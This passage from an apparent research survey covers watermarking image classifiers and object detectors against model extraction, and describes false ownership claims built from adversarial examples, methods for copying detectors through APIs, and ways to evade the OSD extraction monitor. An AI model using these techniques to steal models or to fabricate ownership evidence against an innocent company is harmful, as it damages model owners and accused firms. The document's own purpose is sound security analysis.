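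The choice of V rests on a theoretical argument that copying the model and removing the watermark mostly shift representations along these directions. To support this, Xiao and colleagues compared the directions before and after an attack and found them similar in most settings. Measuring the shift itself would have been stronger evidence.

In CIFAR-10 copies, using L_sim and L_spread together raised the score on Xiao and colleagues' ownership test from 70% to 94%. Xiao and colleagues credit L_spread with this gain, but L_sim alone also reached 94%. Adding L_spread to L_sim reduced the variance of the watermark pictures in the copy by two-thirds, which matters for how the owner tests a suspect model.

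Watermark removal can move the whole group of pictures to a new label without breaking it up. In one experiment, WRK cut the share of pictures given the secret label from 100% to 19.6%, but their representations still formed a tight cluster. The owner therefore counts answers that give either the secret label or a second label that the group tends to move to. If 90 of 150 pictures get the secret label and 30 get the second, the score is 80%.

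Accepting a second label also makes it easier for an innocent model to match the watermark, especially if the owner picks that label after seeing the suspect's answers. Xiao and colleagues found that they could predict the second label from the directions in which each class varies, and they advise choosing a secret label with only one likely second label. The owner could then name both labels in advance.

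The table gives scores for copies made by two extraction attacks, MExMI and ActiveThief, in that order. CIFAR-20 groups the CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad classes, DBPedia contains short texts, and Speech Commands contains spoken words. The last column counts only the secret label.

| Task | Unmarked model | Copies before removal | Copies after WRK | After WRK, secret label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
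| CIFAR-10 | 12.0% | 94.0% / 88.0% | 79.3% / 74.7% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-20 | 6.7% | 85.3% / 81.3% | 70.7% / 64.7% | 56.0% |
| ImageNette | 11.4% | 86.7% / 83.3% | 76.7% / 73.3% | 61.3% |
| DBPedia | 15.4% | 97.3% / 94.3% | 88.7% / 80.6% | 73.5% |
| Speech Commands | 8.7% | 95.0% / 94.0% | 82.1% / 79.4% | 70.1% |

After removal, the copy from ActiveThief scored 64.7% on CIFAR-20, so the abstract is wrong to say that the success rate in copies stays at 70.15% or more. The abstract also calls the combined score a watermark success rate, although the rate for the secret label alone fell as low as 56%. The owner would still have a good case, since 64.7% is almost ten times the score of an unmarked model.

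Two of the older methods damaged this watermark more than WRK did, reducing the score of a CIFAR-10 copy to 72.7%, compared with 79.3% for WRK. None of the removal attacks was designed to remove class-feature watermarks, and WRK targets the kind of mark that these watermarks avoid. An attacker who knew about the made-up class might weaken the watermark further.

A thief could instead try to recognise the owner's test queries and refuse to answer them. Xiao and colleagues tried two anomaly detectors, and the better one ranked a watermark query as more suspicious than an ordinary query only 66% of the time. The watermark lowered the target model's accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on four of the tasks and by 2.7 points on ImageNette.

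Mei and colleagues kept ordinary triggers and relied on their simulated extraction. They aimed to make the T2S watermark withstand pruning, quantization (storing the weights less precisely) and a second extraction, and they report that it resists later removal from their copies.

### Evidence prepared against an innocent model

An owner can respond to removal attacks by requiring fewer matches to prove ownership, but a lower threshold also makes it easier to win a false claim. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied an accuser who falsely claims to own a model that a company trained itself. Szyller and Asokan, who were part of that group, had also worked on DAWN.

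To make a false ownership claim, the accuser uses adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause a classifier to misclassify them. These errors often transfer between models. If the accuser's model classifies a slightly altered picture of a cat as a dog, an independent model trained on similar data may well do the same. The accuser fills the secret list of test inputs with pictures that any model for the task is likely to misclassify, and claims that they are a watermark.

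Liu and colleagues assume that the accuser has data similar to the suspect's training data but knows nothing about the suspect model, which need not exist yet. They surveyed 16 ownership schemes and attacked six:

- the watermark of Adi and colleagues
- the entangled watermark
- DAWN
- a "blind" watermark, whose marked images closely resemble ordinary ones
- a fingerprint, which identifies a model by errors it already makes
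- dataset inference, which tests whether a model learned from the owner's data.

Liu and colleagues considered three thresholds for each scheme. The most lenient is the highest match rate among independent models, and the strictest is the lowest match rate among models derived from the owner's. The middle threshold averages the match rates of both kinds of model, and they consider it the most sensible in practice. The table gives the middle threshold, then the strictest, for five schemes. The innocent model had a different architecture from the accuser's and shared no training images with it. "ImageNet" here means a subset of ten ImageNet classes.

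| Scheme | CIFAR-10, thresholds | CIFAR-10, innocent model | ImageNet, thresholds | ImageNet, innocent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 29.0% / 48.0% | 94.3% | 23.5% / 32.0% | 72.6% |
| Entangled | 32.9% / 64.0% | 69.3% | 37.5% / 63.0% | 87.6% |
| Blind | 61.5% / 100% | 94.3% | 65.0% / 100% | 72.6% |
| DAWN | 38.5% / 76.0% | 69.3% | 42.5% / 82.0% | 87.6% |
| Fingerprint | 57.5% / 87.0% | 94.3% | 30.0% / 46.0% | 72.6% |

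The innocent model exceeded the middle threshold in every case. Liu and colleagues report that it also exceeded the strictest threshold for every watermark except the blind watermark, but DAWN's 69.3% on CIFAR-10 is also below the 76.0% required there. The false claim against DAWN did pass the strictest threshold when the two models shared an architecture or training data.

DAWN's standard would not have protected the innocent company. A rate of 69% is above the 50% threshold, and the binomial formula gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for 69 chance matches out of 100 with ten classes. The formula only rules out chance, which the accuser didn't rely on. Random labels drawn with a secret key have the same limitation if the accuser can draw the label first and then prepare the picture.

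The attack takes little compute. Making the CIFAR-10 pictures took about 14 minutes on one graphics card, plus 18 minutes for each of ten extra models that the accuser used to improve the transfer. The accuser's model can also be less accurate than the suspect's, since one with 75.0% accuracy was enough to pass the middle thresholds against an innocent model with 86.3%.

Liu and colleagues also attacked Amazon's Rekognition service, which detects features of faces. The service gave the accuser's chosen answer for 68% of the pictures. They count this as a success against all six schemes, but the task had only two labels, so random guessing would match 50% of the time. DAWN's middle and strictest thresholds for this task were 26% and 45%, both below that rate. The probability of getting at least 68 matches out of 100 by guessing is about 1 in 5,000, which falls far short of DAWN's standard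 of proof. The result shows that prepared pictures can fool a commercial service, but it is less convincing as a false ownership claim than the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results.

### Counterfeit evidence about training data

Dataset inference needs no watermark. The owner measures how far the training images lie from the suspect model's decision boundaries and compares these distances with those for public images. Training images usually lie further from a model's boundaries, so a large difference suggests that the suspect model learned from the owner's data, directly or through a copy.

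A dishonest accuser can fake this evidence by slightly altering the images before registering them, so that they lie far from the decision boundaries of almost any model for the task. On a scale where 100% is the strongest evidence, innocent models then scored between 98.6% and 100% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The Rekognition service scored 0% in an honest test, so it had probably not learned from the accuser's data, but it scored 99.9% with altered images.

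This test seems unreliable even when the accuser is honest. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, an independent model scored as high as 90.0%, while a model derived from the owner's scored as low as 72.8%. Some of the same researchers had already reported that dataset inference gives false alarms when two companies train on separate data of the same kind.

### Dated commitments and a trusted judge

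Szyller and colleagues had anticipated some kinds of cheating. Under their procedure, the owner publishes a commitment to the model on a public, timestamped record such as a blockchain. A commitment is a short code computed from the model file. It doesn't reveal the file, but the owner can't later present a different file that matches the code. The owner then publishes a commitment to each client's watermark and updates it as the client sends more queries.

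In a dispute, the owner gives the model and the watermark to a judge whom both sides trust to keep them secret. The judge could be a program running on protected hardware. The judge checks that:

1. the files fit the published commitments, and the owner registered the model before the watermark
2. the suspect model gives enough of the marked answers
3. the owner's own model does not give them, since DAWN alters only the API's answers.

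The judge also adjusts the false-alarm probability for the number of watermarks the owner has registered. The accused company can respond by showing that it registered its own model first.

Dated commitments work well against a thief who plants a second watermark in a stolen model and claims to own it, because the thief's commitment will have the later date. Xiao and colleagues tried such an attack on their class-feature watermark. The owner's mark still scored at least 92.7% in copies, so both sides could show a watermark and ownership would depend on the dates. The test, which they describe as one against false claims, involved only stolen models, so it doesn't show whether an accuser could use a class-feature watermark against an innocent company.

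DAWN's procedure gives companies with newer models less protection against false claims. It compares the dates of the two models, but the published rules do not require the watermark to be older than the suspect model. An accuser with the older model could wait for a competitor to release one, find inputs on which the two models disagree, and register the competitor's answers as a watermark. This watermark would appear to pass all three checks.

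Liu and colleagues assume stricter rules, under which the evidence must be older than the suspect model and the judge checks that DAWN's secret key produces the marked answers. Their attack still works because the accuser prepares and registers the pictures before the suspect model exists. The small changes made to a picture usually leave DAWN's coarse description of it intact, so the key still produces the right answer for more than 88% of the pictures, and the accuser can discard the rest.

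The third check catches the simplest version, in which the accuser's own model also misclassifies the pictures. Liu and colleagues discuss this check as a possible addition, although DAWN's procedure already includes it. They argue that an accuser can get past it by retraining the model to classify those pictures correctly. This seems right, since a network can easily memorise 100 pictures, and the innocent model will match them just as often because the pictures don't change. The accuser would only have to register the retrained model before the watermark.

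A judge could also check that DAWN's hash would have selected each picture for marking. At the marking rate of the large CIFAR-10 model, the accuser would have to try about 900 pictures to find each usable one. The check would make a false claim slower to prepare but still possible.

### Proposed remedies

As one remedy, Liu and colleagues propose that the judge train several independent models and run the accuser's evidence on them. If these models also look stolen, the judge rejects the claim. But an accuser who could submit claims freely might learn enough about the judge's models to prepare evidence that makes only the suspect model look stolen. The judge would therefore have to limit the number of claims or charge for them. The remedy also depends on dated evidence, because an accuser who can study the suspect model first can make pictures that fool that model alone, and the judge's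 models will not look stolen. As far as Liu and colleagues knew, no existing model had a timestamp.

Alternatively, the judge could choose the secret inputs. The owner would then have to involve the judge for every watermarked model it released, even though most would never be disputed. The judge can't choose the inputs for DAWN, which takes its marked inputs from clients' queries. Letting the judge choose doesn't fix dataset inference either, because the accuser can alter the training data beforehand.

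For DAWN, Liu and colleagues suggest that clients sign their queries digitally, so that a provider can't alter a picture and pretend that a client sent it. To reduce the overhead, a client could sign a summary of many queries at once. A dishonest provider could still have a friendly client send pictures that the provider had prepared. The judge could penalise clients who sign such pictures, but Liu and colleagues doubt this would always be realistic.

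A company can also protect its own model with adversarial training, which teaches the model to classify altered pictures correctly. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the innocent model's match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and training takes 3 to 30 times as long. The company would have to accept these drawbacks even though it had copied nothing, and 32.5% is still above the middle threshold of 29.0% for the scheme of Adi and colleagues.

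## Copying object detectors and the obstacles to watermarking their outputs

The watermarks described so far protect models that return a label or a piece of text. An object detector returns a list of boxes, which changes how an attacker copies it and what an owner can hide in its outputs.

The basic attack is the same as for a classifier, but the choice of images matters more. The copy of the bird classifier could learn even from pictures of sofas, but a street-scene detector will usually return nothing for a sofa, because it drops every box with a low confidence score. The attacker therefore needs pictures of the kinds of object the target can detect.

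### Copying with artificial pictures

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitated Detectors*, met this need with a text-to-image model. The attacker starts with a few real photographs, generates more objects and assembles them into scenes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MEAOD*, object that some of the generated objects are poor and that the scenes have no background, so the attacker learns less from the target's answers than it would by using real photographs.

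*SODM* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) included the *Imitated Detectors* attack in a comparison. The target was a RetinaNet, a common detector design, trained on VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 20 object categories. The target had an mAP50 of 76.9%. With 12,000 queries, the attack produced a copy with an mAP50 of 61.2%, about 80% of the target's score.

Zhang, An and colleagues' own attack needs no real photographs for training. The attacker first sends pictures from the internet to the API to find out which categories it recognises. ChatGPT then writes descriptions of scenes with those objects, and the image generator Stable Diffusion turns the descriptions into pictures. The attacker also makes altered versions of these generated pictures, some with random patches erased and some with small changes designed to confuse a detector. A copy trained on the altered versions reached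 93% of the target's score.

The number of queries behind this result is unclear, because the paper lists 8,993 for the two altered sets together but 9,460 for one of them alone. The comparison with *Knockoff Nets* is also hard to accept, because that attack reached only 27% of the target's score with 35,780 queries, while Li, Shi and colleagues reached 55–72% with 10,000 randomly chosen photographs in their own tests.

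*Data-free* attacks, in which a second network generates the queries, also apply to object detectors. *Data-Free Model Extraction Attacks in the Context of Object Detection* (2023) extends them from predicting classes to predicting box coordinates.

### Copying with real photographs

Li, Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of photographs and knows the target's categories. In their test on everyday scenes, the target was trained on COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and the attacker had the photographs from VOC. In their driving test, the target was trained on nuImages, and the attacker had street photographs from BDD100K. The attacker could make 10,000 queries, which would cost $10–20 at the API prices quoted earlier.

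The attacker spends 6,000 queries on photographs from this stock, choosing them in rounds. After each round, the attacker trains a copy and uses it to compute an uncertainty score for every remaining photograph:

U = Σᵢ [ oᵢ (1 − (pᵢ − qᵢ))² × Σⱼ (1 − IoUᵢⱼ) ]

For each object i that the copy finds, oᵢ is the copy's confidence that an object is present, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of the two most likely categories. IoUᵢⱼ is the overlap between the copy's best box for the object and another candidate box j.

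Suppose the copy is 90% confident that it has found an object, assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "bus" and 0.4 to "truck", and has two other candidate boxes with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.6. The object then adds 0.9 × 0.9² × 0.5, or about 0.36, to the photograph's score. An obvious car, with class probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02 and two candidate boxes that both overlap by 0.95, adds only 0.0004. The attacker sends the photographs with the highest scores, because the target's answers to them should improve the copy most.

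The other 4,000 queries are search-engine pictures of categories that are still rare in the attacker's data, such as traffic cones. The attacker also cleans up the target's outputs before training by dropping low-confidence boxes and adding objects that the target missed but the copy detects consistently across several sizes of the same photograph.

The table gives the copy's mAP50 as a percentage of the target's, first for randomly chosen photographs and then for the full attack. YOLO is a family of fast detectors, and Fast R-CNN is an older two-stage design.

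| Target | Copy | Everyday scenes | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv5 | 62.2% / 71.3% | 70.2% / 80.5% |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv7 | 54.8% / 65.3% | 55.3% / 69.7% |
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv7 | 62.6% / 67.9% | 61.1% / 75.5% |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv5 | 55.7% / 65.1% | 61.2% / 72.5% |
| YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | 57.7% / 64.9% | 64.8% / 74.4% |
| Fast R-CNN | YOLOv5 | 72.2% / 80.7% | 67.0% / 85.0% |

Li, Shi and colleagues report that the attack achieves over 70% even when the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture. The eight results with different architectures average 73%, but three of the four results for everyday scenes are below 70%.

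They also conclude that good query images matter more than knowing the architecture, and the table supports this. The full attack scored 5 to 18 percentage points higher than using random photographs. For the YOLOv5 and YOLOv7 targets, switching the copy to the other architecture changed the full attack's result by between −5.0 and +2.8 points. However, most of these networks have similar designs. In Zhang, An and colleagues' experiments, which used the same pictures for each copy, an older design called SSD reached 77% of the target's score, while two other designs reached 94%.

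The percentages for Fast R-CNN are high mainly because it was the weakest target. On everyday scenes, every copy in the table had an mAP50 between 42% and 46%, whether the target had 55% or 70%. The attacker's data and training seem to have limited these copies more than the target's quality did.

Search-engine pictures helped only in combination with the other steps. They slightly lowered the copy's score on both tasks when added to randomly chosen photographs. When the photographs were chosen by uncertainty, adding the pictures raised the copy's score on driving from 73.6% to 79.8% of the target's but made no difference on everyday scenes. More queries also helped, but with budgets of up to 25,000, the copies' scores levelled off at no more than about 86% of the target's.

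Training a copy for the driving task took 27–28 hours on two graphics cards, compared with 81–127 hours for the targets. An attacker who cares only about common categories, such as pedestrians, can get a more accurate copy by ignoring the rest. For classifiers, *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), which analyses 180 attack configurations, reports that attacks using training images from the target's own field outperformed earlier attacks, even when the attacker knew less about the target.

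Li, Shi and colleagues argue that watermarks do not work against their attack, because a copy trained on real photographs with an ordinary loss learns too little about the target's decision boundaries. They did not test this. The argument may hold for marks trained into the target, but it is much weaker for response marking, which puts altered answers directly into the copy's training data.

### Catching the attacker during the queries

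A provider could instead try to stop extraction as it happens. *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a monitor called OSD. It relies on the fact that someone copying a detector needs as many kinds of object as possible, while most customers repeatedly send similar pictures.

The provider first trains an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. It then picks about 20,000 reference points from its training data, spread evenly over the range of those lists. For each customer, the monitor records which reference points lie close to an object in the customer's queries. The measure of suspicion is

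v = (covered reference points / all reference points) / number of queries

Suppose a car park operator sends 1,000 pictures that cover 200 of the 20,000 points, and an attacker sends 1,000 pictures that cover 3,000. The attacker's v is then 15 times as high. A customer whose v exceeds a threshold becomes a suspect.

To avoid blocking honest customers, the monitor then tests the suspects by randomly shifting the edges of large boxes in its answers. A copy trained on these answers gets worse at finding large objects. If the attacker uses the copy to choose further queries, as in *MEAOD*, those queries should contain fewer large objects. The monitor divides the new share of large objects by the old one and blocks the suspect if the ratio is low enough. For example, if the share falls from 40% to 24%, the ratio is 0.6.

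Li, Pu and colleagues tested OSD with four detector designs on three kinds of photograph (everyday, driving and aerial), making 12 settings. Each setting had eight attacks and 20 simulated honest customers. The monitor correctly classified 86–100% of the attacks and customers in each setting. The published rates imply that, across all settings, it missed 14 of the 96 attacks and blocked 4–5% of the honest customers.

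That is a good result for a monitor, but if a service had 10,000 customers and 10 were attackers, OSD would catch eight or nine of them and also block more than 400 honest customers. Two monitors designed for classifiers did far worse on detectors, with accuracy of 39–68%, below the 71% they would have scored by labeling everyone honest.

By the time OSD detected an attacker, the copy had reached only 7–14% of the target's mAP50. The monitor increased the time per query by 10–23%.

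Attackers who know about the monitor can add pictures without relevant objects, or send only common categories. Li, Pu and colleagues tried this in eight of the settings and report that the defence remained strong. But if the mix of attackers and honest customers was the same as before, missed attacks rose from 8 to 23 out of 64. With Fast R-CNN on everyday scenes, the monitor missed seven of the eight attacks, although its accuracy was 71%.

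Li, Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few kinds of attack, that an attacker can spread queries over several accounts, and that honest users flagged as suspects receive shifted boxes. Their test for suspects also seems to depend on attackers choosing their queries as they go. If an attacker collects all the photographs in advance and sends them in random order, the monitor has no change to measure. Koda and Morikawa use this kind of attack in their experiments, and their assumption that an API server cannot reliably identify attackers still seems reasonable.

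### Comparing two lists of boxes

To recognise a copy, the owner has to compare its answers with the target's. With a classifier, this means comparing two labels, but with a detector the owner first has to work out which boxes show the same object. Suppose the target finds a person and a car in a street photograph, and the car's box has centre (320, 200), width 100 and height 50. Given the same photograph, a suspect service returns boxes for a bicycle, a person and a car, with the car's box having centre (322, 199), width 104 and height 51.

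Koda and Morikawa pair two boxes if they have the same category and their IoU is above a threshold η. The two car boxes have an IoU of 0.92, so they form a pair for most values of η. The bicycle has no matching box, so it is left out of the comparison.

If the owner sets the IoU threshold η too low, the test can pair boxes around different objects. At 0.4, it can pair a car with its neighbour in a row of parked cars, because two equal boxes 100 wide and offset sideways by 40 have an IoU of 0.43. A high threshold can discard the evidence. If the watermark makes a box 20% wider and 20% higher, its IoU with the original is 0.69, so a threshold of 0.7 would exclude the boxes that carry the mark. A watermark that removes boxes would need a different test, since it leaves nothing to pair.

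Two separately trained detectors will rarely return the same numbers, even for the same car. DAWN's false-alarm calculation used a probability of 1/m for a chance match, but box widths have no such fixed probability, because the chance of a match depends on how close the widths must be. If one detector returns a width of 100.0, another will almost never return exactly that width but will nearly always come within 20% of it.

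The owner therefore has to look for an average shift across many boxes. Suppose the widths from an independent detector vary around the target's with a standard deviation of 8%. A single car's box that is 5% too wide is then very little evidence. Over 100 cars, however, the average has a standard error of 0.8%, so an average excess of 5% would be more than six standard errors from zero.

This calculation assumes the errors are independent, which is doubtful. If a competitor's annotators drew slightly loose boxes around small cars, the competitor's detector would make all 100 boxes too wide, and testing more cars would not help. The same problem arises for classifiers when every secret input has the same trigger.

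Koda and Morikawa require a test that scores every watermarked model higher than every model without the watermark. In a real dispute, the owner has one suspect model and needs to know how high an innocent model can score. No simple formula like the binomial gives the answer, so the owner has to train independent detectors and measure their scores.

### What a provider can alter in a street scene

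Most published methods for backdooring detectors start by adding a patch, such as a small coloured square, to the training images. If a provider returned each photograph with the patch added, the attacker could remove the trigger just by storing the returned boxes with the original photograph, which the attacker took or downloaded and still has.

The trigger therefore has to be something already in the attacker's pictures, such as a certain type of car. It also has to be common enough, because an attacker who wanted to copy only the common categories would never learn a watermark attached to a rare one, such as animals in a driving task.

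The provider can still change the answers themselves. Changing categories would make the simple statistics usable again, because a category either matches or does not. But if the API labels a pedestrian as a traffic light, or returns no box for the pedestrian, an attacker who draws the boxes onto some of the photographs can see the mistake. A customer who uses the answers to decide when a vehicle should brake could hit the pedestrian.

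Such errors are also harder to keep rare than with a classifier, since one photograph often contains several objects. The COCO photographs in Koda and Morikawa's experiments contain about six objects each. If a provider removed 2% of the boxes at random, about 11% of these photographs would be missing at least one object. The clean-up step in *MEAOD* adds objects that the copy can find and the target left out, so it might undo part of the watermark.

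### Backdoors designed for detectors

Koda and Morikawa reviewed the existing backdoors by what each of them has to alter:

- In BadDet, Chan and colleagues put a patch on training images and then remove boxes or change categories. An untargeted attack by Luo and colleagues works in a similar way.
- Cheng and colleagues leave the annotations correct and control where on the image the patch goes.
- Ma and colleagues use image scaling, in which a picture changes its content when software shrinks it to the size the detector needs.
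- In another attack by Ma and colleagues, the trigger is a particular blue T-shirt. The backdoored detector fails to find people who wear it.
- The clean-image attack by Chen and colleagues changes only the labels and relies on triggers that occur naturally.

Snarski and colleagues used a patch to protect a dataset. A detector trained on their marked images learns a backdoor, which the dataset's owner can later test for. This works because the owner publishes the images, so anyone who takes the dataset takes the patches too. The owner of a prediction API can't plant patches this way, because customers supply the images.

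Koda and Morikawa judge these methods by three criteria. A watermark is practical if the provider can get it into a copy under realistic conditions, stealthy if attackers can't detect it, and function-preserving if it doesn't affect honest customers.

| Method | Alters images | Changes categories or removes boxes | Practical | Stealthy | Preserves function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet | yes | yes | no | no | no |
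| Untargeted attack | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Patch with correct annotations | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Image scaling | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Blue T-shirt | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Clean-image attack | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dataset watermark | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Every other method either alters the images, which an attacker can replace, or introduces serious errors into the detector's outputs. Koda and Morikawa avoid both problems by slightly resizing some bounding boxes and leaving the images and categories unchanged.

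### How good the three criteria are

The practicality criterion correctly rules out altered images, but a method can meet it and still fail. The blue T-shirt counts as practical because it doesn't require altering images. But if only one in 10,000 of the attacker's images shows such a T-shirt, a copy made with 10,000 queries would be trained on about one altered answer. A stricter criterion would also require the trigger to appear often in likely attackers' queries.

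How well a watermark is hidden depends on how closely the attacker inspects the outputs. Koda and Morikawa mainly consider an attacker who checks them by eye, and a slightly enlarged box is very well hidden from such an attacker. An attacker could also measure the boxes, for instance against a few hundred human annotations or a second detector's outputs. In principle, if the owner can find a watermark by averaging over many objects, an attacker can too, but the attacker would have to average over the right objects without knowing the secret trigger. The table also overstates the stealth of methods that alter images, because anyone who compares the returned image with the original will notice the patch.

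Strictly speaking, no watermark that alters responses fully preserves function, because honest customers receive the altered responses too. Koda and Morikawa's practical standard is that the effect should be as small as possible. How much a customer can tolerate depends on the use. A shop that counts visitors won't notice if a box is 5% too tall, but a driver-assistance system that estimates distance from the height of a pedestrian's box would place someone 20 metres away at about 19 metres. Making the boxes shorter would be worse, because the person would seem further away than they are. mAP50 barely reflects either change, so a provider can't rely on it alone to show that the watermark is harmless.

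None of the three criteria measures the strength of the evidence. A watermark could meet all three and still disappear when the attacker fine-tunes the copy, or appear by chance in a competitor's detector. The experiments have to test for both problems separately.

### Untried methods and recent detector watermarks

Nobody seems to have tried DAWN's random errors or entangled watermarks on an object detector. Koda and Morikawa write only that classifier methods are not straightforward to extend to detectors.

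To adapt DAWN, a provider would have to choose individual objects rather than whole images, and give a chosen object the same wrong label each time it appears. This would be difficult in video, where the same car appears in dozens of successive frames at slightly different sizes and angles. If the detector labelled the car a bus in only one frame, the error would stand out. It is also unclear whether a detector memorises wrong labels for single objects as readily as a classifier does for whole images.

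The closest experiment to a test of unrelated random errors is a variation on Koda and Morikawa's method. They picked objects at random and altered the boxes of any objects that resembled them, instead of choosing one compact group of similar objects. The copies still learned the mark, but the test for it was less reliable on two of the three datasets. The rule for altering boxes still depends on what the objects look like, so the errors are not unrelated.

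Entangled watermarks are difficult to apply to detectors because the entanglement loss compares one representation per image, while a detector's layers represent many positions in the image, often at several scales. The provider would first have to decide which parts of these representations belong to a marked object. Training would then have to entangle the representations of marked and ordinary objects without making the detector worse at telling objects apart or locating them.

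Other watermarks for detectors mostly address the theft of model files. *A Black-Box Watermarking Modulation for Object Detection Models* (2024) links visual information to the meaning of text and addresses the misuse and redistribution of models. According to its abstract, no effective method for detectors existed at the time.

In *Copyright Verification and Traceability for Remote Sensing Object Detection Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) protect detectors for satellite and aerial images against illegal copying and dishonest resale. They train the model on trigger images, which the owner can later send to a suspect's API. They also write a fingerprint into some of the most important weights so the owner can find out which buyer leaked the model. They report good resistance to fine-tuning and pruning, but mention no test against extraction in the abstract.

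*Robust and Stealthy White-Box Watermarking for Intellectual Property Protection* (2026) puts the whole mark in the weights of such detectors. The owner selects pairs of weights that hardly affect accuracy, and each pair encodes one bit according to which weight is larger. The owner also simulates attempts to remove the mark during training. The owner recovered the mark in every test of an unmodified model, but reading it requires access to the suspect model's weights.

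The same paper criticises tests that rely on queries. The suspect can claim that the owner picked special inputs, and the owner can claim that the suspect altered the outputs before returning them. The experiments with false ownership claims showed that both complaints are reasonable. But a mark in the weights can't replace these tests when the suspect trained a new detector on the API's outputs, because there is no reason to expect the new weights to have the same order.

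Recent watermarks against model extraction have been designed for classifiers. *ComMark* (2025) tests its watermark against three extraction attacks, with full scores and with labels alone, on models that recognise objects, faces and traffic signs. The traffic-sign model identifies the sign in a picture but does not locate it in a street scene. *DeepTracer* (2025) also tests image classifiers, and treats a watermark success rate above 20% as evidence of copying. Koda and Morikawa's method therefore seems to be the only published watermark designed for detectors that an attacker copies through an API.

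## How bounding-box watermarking works

In bounding-box watermarking, the API slightly enlarges the boxes around one kind of object, such as small cars. Because this is a form of response marking, the owner can add it to a finished detector without retraining.

### Finding a trigger in the training data

The owner uses the correct boxes to crop every object out of the target's training photographs, then passes each crop through a feature extractor E. Like OSD's encoder, E is a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. Koda and Morikawa used EfficientNet-B4, a publicly available image classifier. If the list has m numbers, each of the n training objects becomes a point in m-dimensional space.

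The owner also picks p, the share of objects to alter, and looks for a dense group of about n × p points. The experiments used values of 1%, 2% and 3% for p. VOC07, one of the three datasets, has 7,844 training objects, so 2% is about 157 objects.

The owner finds the group with DBSCAN, a clustering method from *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise* (Ester, Kriegel and colleagues, 1996). DBSCAN has two settings, a radius ε and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least that many points lie within ε of it. DBSCAN starts a cluster from a core point, adds every point within ε of it, and repeats this from each new core point until there are no more points to add. Points that belong to no cluster count as noise.

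Koda and Morikawa's search starts with a tiny ε and raises it step by step until the largest cluster has about n × p members. For example, suppose seven objects have one feature each, with values 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 4.0, 4.6 and 9.0, and the owner wants a cluster of four. Let the minimum be two points, including the point itself. At ε = 0.1, only 1.2 and 1.3 form a cluster. At ε = 0.2, the first four values form one cluster, and the search stops.

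Koda and Morikawa call the result the most compact cluster, but "dense" would be more accurate than "compact". In the example, the values 1.0 and 1.5 are in the same cluster although they are 0.5 apart. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.cluster.DBSCAN* documentation, ε does not limit the distance between points in a cluster. A cluster could therefore be a long chain with very different objects at its two ends. A higher minimum number of points makes thin chains less likely, but the published pseudocode specifies only ε.

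The search can also miss its target size. If a small increase in ε joins two groups, the largest cluster might jump from 90 objects to 300. Clusters don't normally shrink as ε grows, so the pseudocode would probably never stop. The owner would then have to change p or accept a cluster further from the intended size.

Once the search succeeds, the owner stores the final radius ε̄ and the set Z̄ of feature lists in the chosen cluster. An object o has the trigger if its features are close to those of any member:

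T(o) = 1 if dist(E(o), z) < ε̄ for at least one z in Z̄, and 0 otherwise

With the values above, a new object at 1.6 has the trigger because it is 0.1 from a member. An object at 1.8 does not, because its nearest member is 0.3 away.

The owner doesn't specify what kind of object the search should find. On VOC07 at 2%, it found a group that Koda and Morikawa describe as "compact cars". At 1%, it found very coarse crops with little visible detail, perhaps because the feature extractor produces similar features for blurred pictures of different things. An owner should therefore look at the crops before using a cluster.

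### Why the trigger objects should resemble each other

Koda and Morikawa want a compact cluster partly because a copy can learn it more easily. In their VOC07 experiments, the attacker's photographs contain 7,012 objects, so marking 2% of them gives about 140 marked boxes. If nearly all of these show small cars, the copy has about 140 examples of a single rule, but if they are spread over chairs, dogs and bottles, it has to learn many separate exceptions from a few examples each.

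The other reason is that an attacker should find it harder to collect correctly annotated trigger objects and retrain the copy on them. This argument is weaker as it stands, because at a given p, 1,000 randomly chosen objects contain about 1,000 × p trigger objects, no matter how similar they are to each other.

A better argument for a compact trigger is that retraining on correct boxes for other objects does less to remove the watermark. Retraining on ordinary chairs could easily change the copy's boxes for a few marked chairs, but it should have little effect on its boxes for small cars. But an attacker who discovers that small cars are the trigger can correct most of the marked boxes at once, which would be much harder with a scattered trigger.

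### Answering a query

When a photograph arrives, the target model detects the objects as usual. The API crops each object using its predicted box, computes the features with E and checks whether T(o) = 1. If so, it changes the box from (a, b, w, h) to

(a, b, δ_w × w, δ_h × h)

The centre (a, b) stays fixed, and δ_w and δ_h are the factors for width and height. In the experiments the two factors are equal, so a single δ describes the change. The boxes of all other objects stay the same.

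Setting δ = 1.05 enlarges a small car's box from 100 by 50 pixels to 105 by 52.5. The left and right edges each move outwards by 2.5 pixels, and the top and bottom edges by 1.25. The original box lies inside the new one, so their IoU is the ratio of their areas, 5,000/5,512.5, or 0.907. In general, the IoU is 1/δ² for an enlarged box and δ² for a shrunken one. The table shows how each of the six values of δ that Koda and Morikawa tested would change this car's box.

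| δ | Box returned | IoU with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 × 40 | 0.640 |
| 0.9 | 90 × 45 | 0.810 |
| 0.95 | 95 × 47.5 | 0.903 |
| 1.05 | 105 × 52.5 | 0.907 |
| 1.1 | 110 × 55 | 0.826 |
| 1.2 | 120 × 60 | 0.694 |

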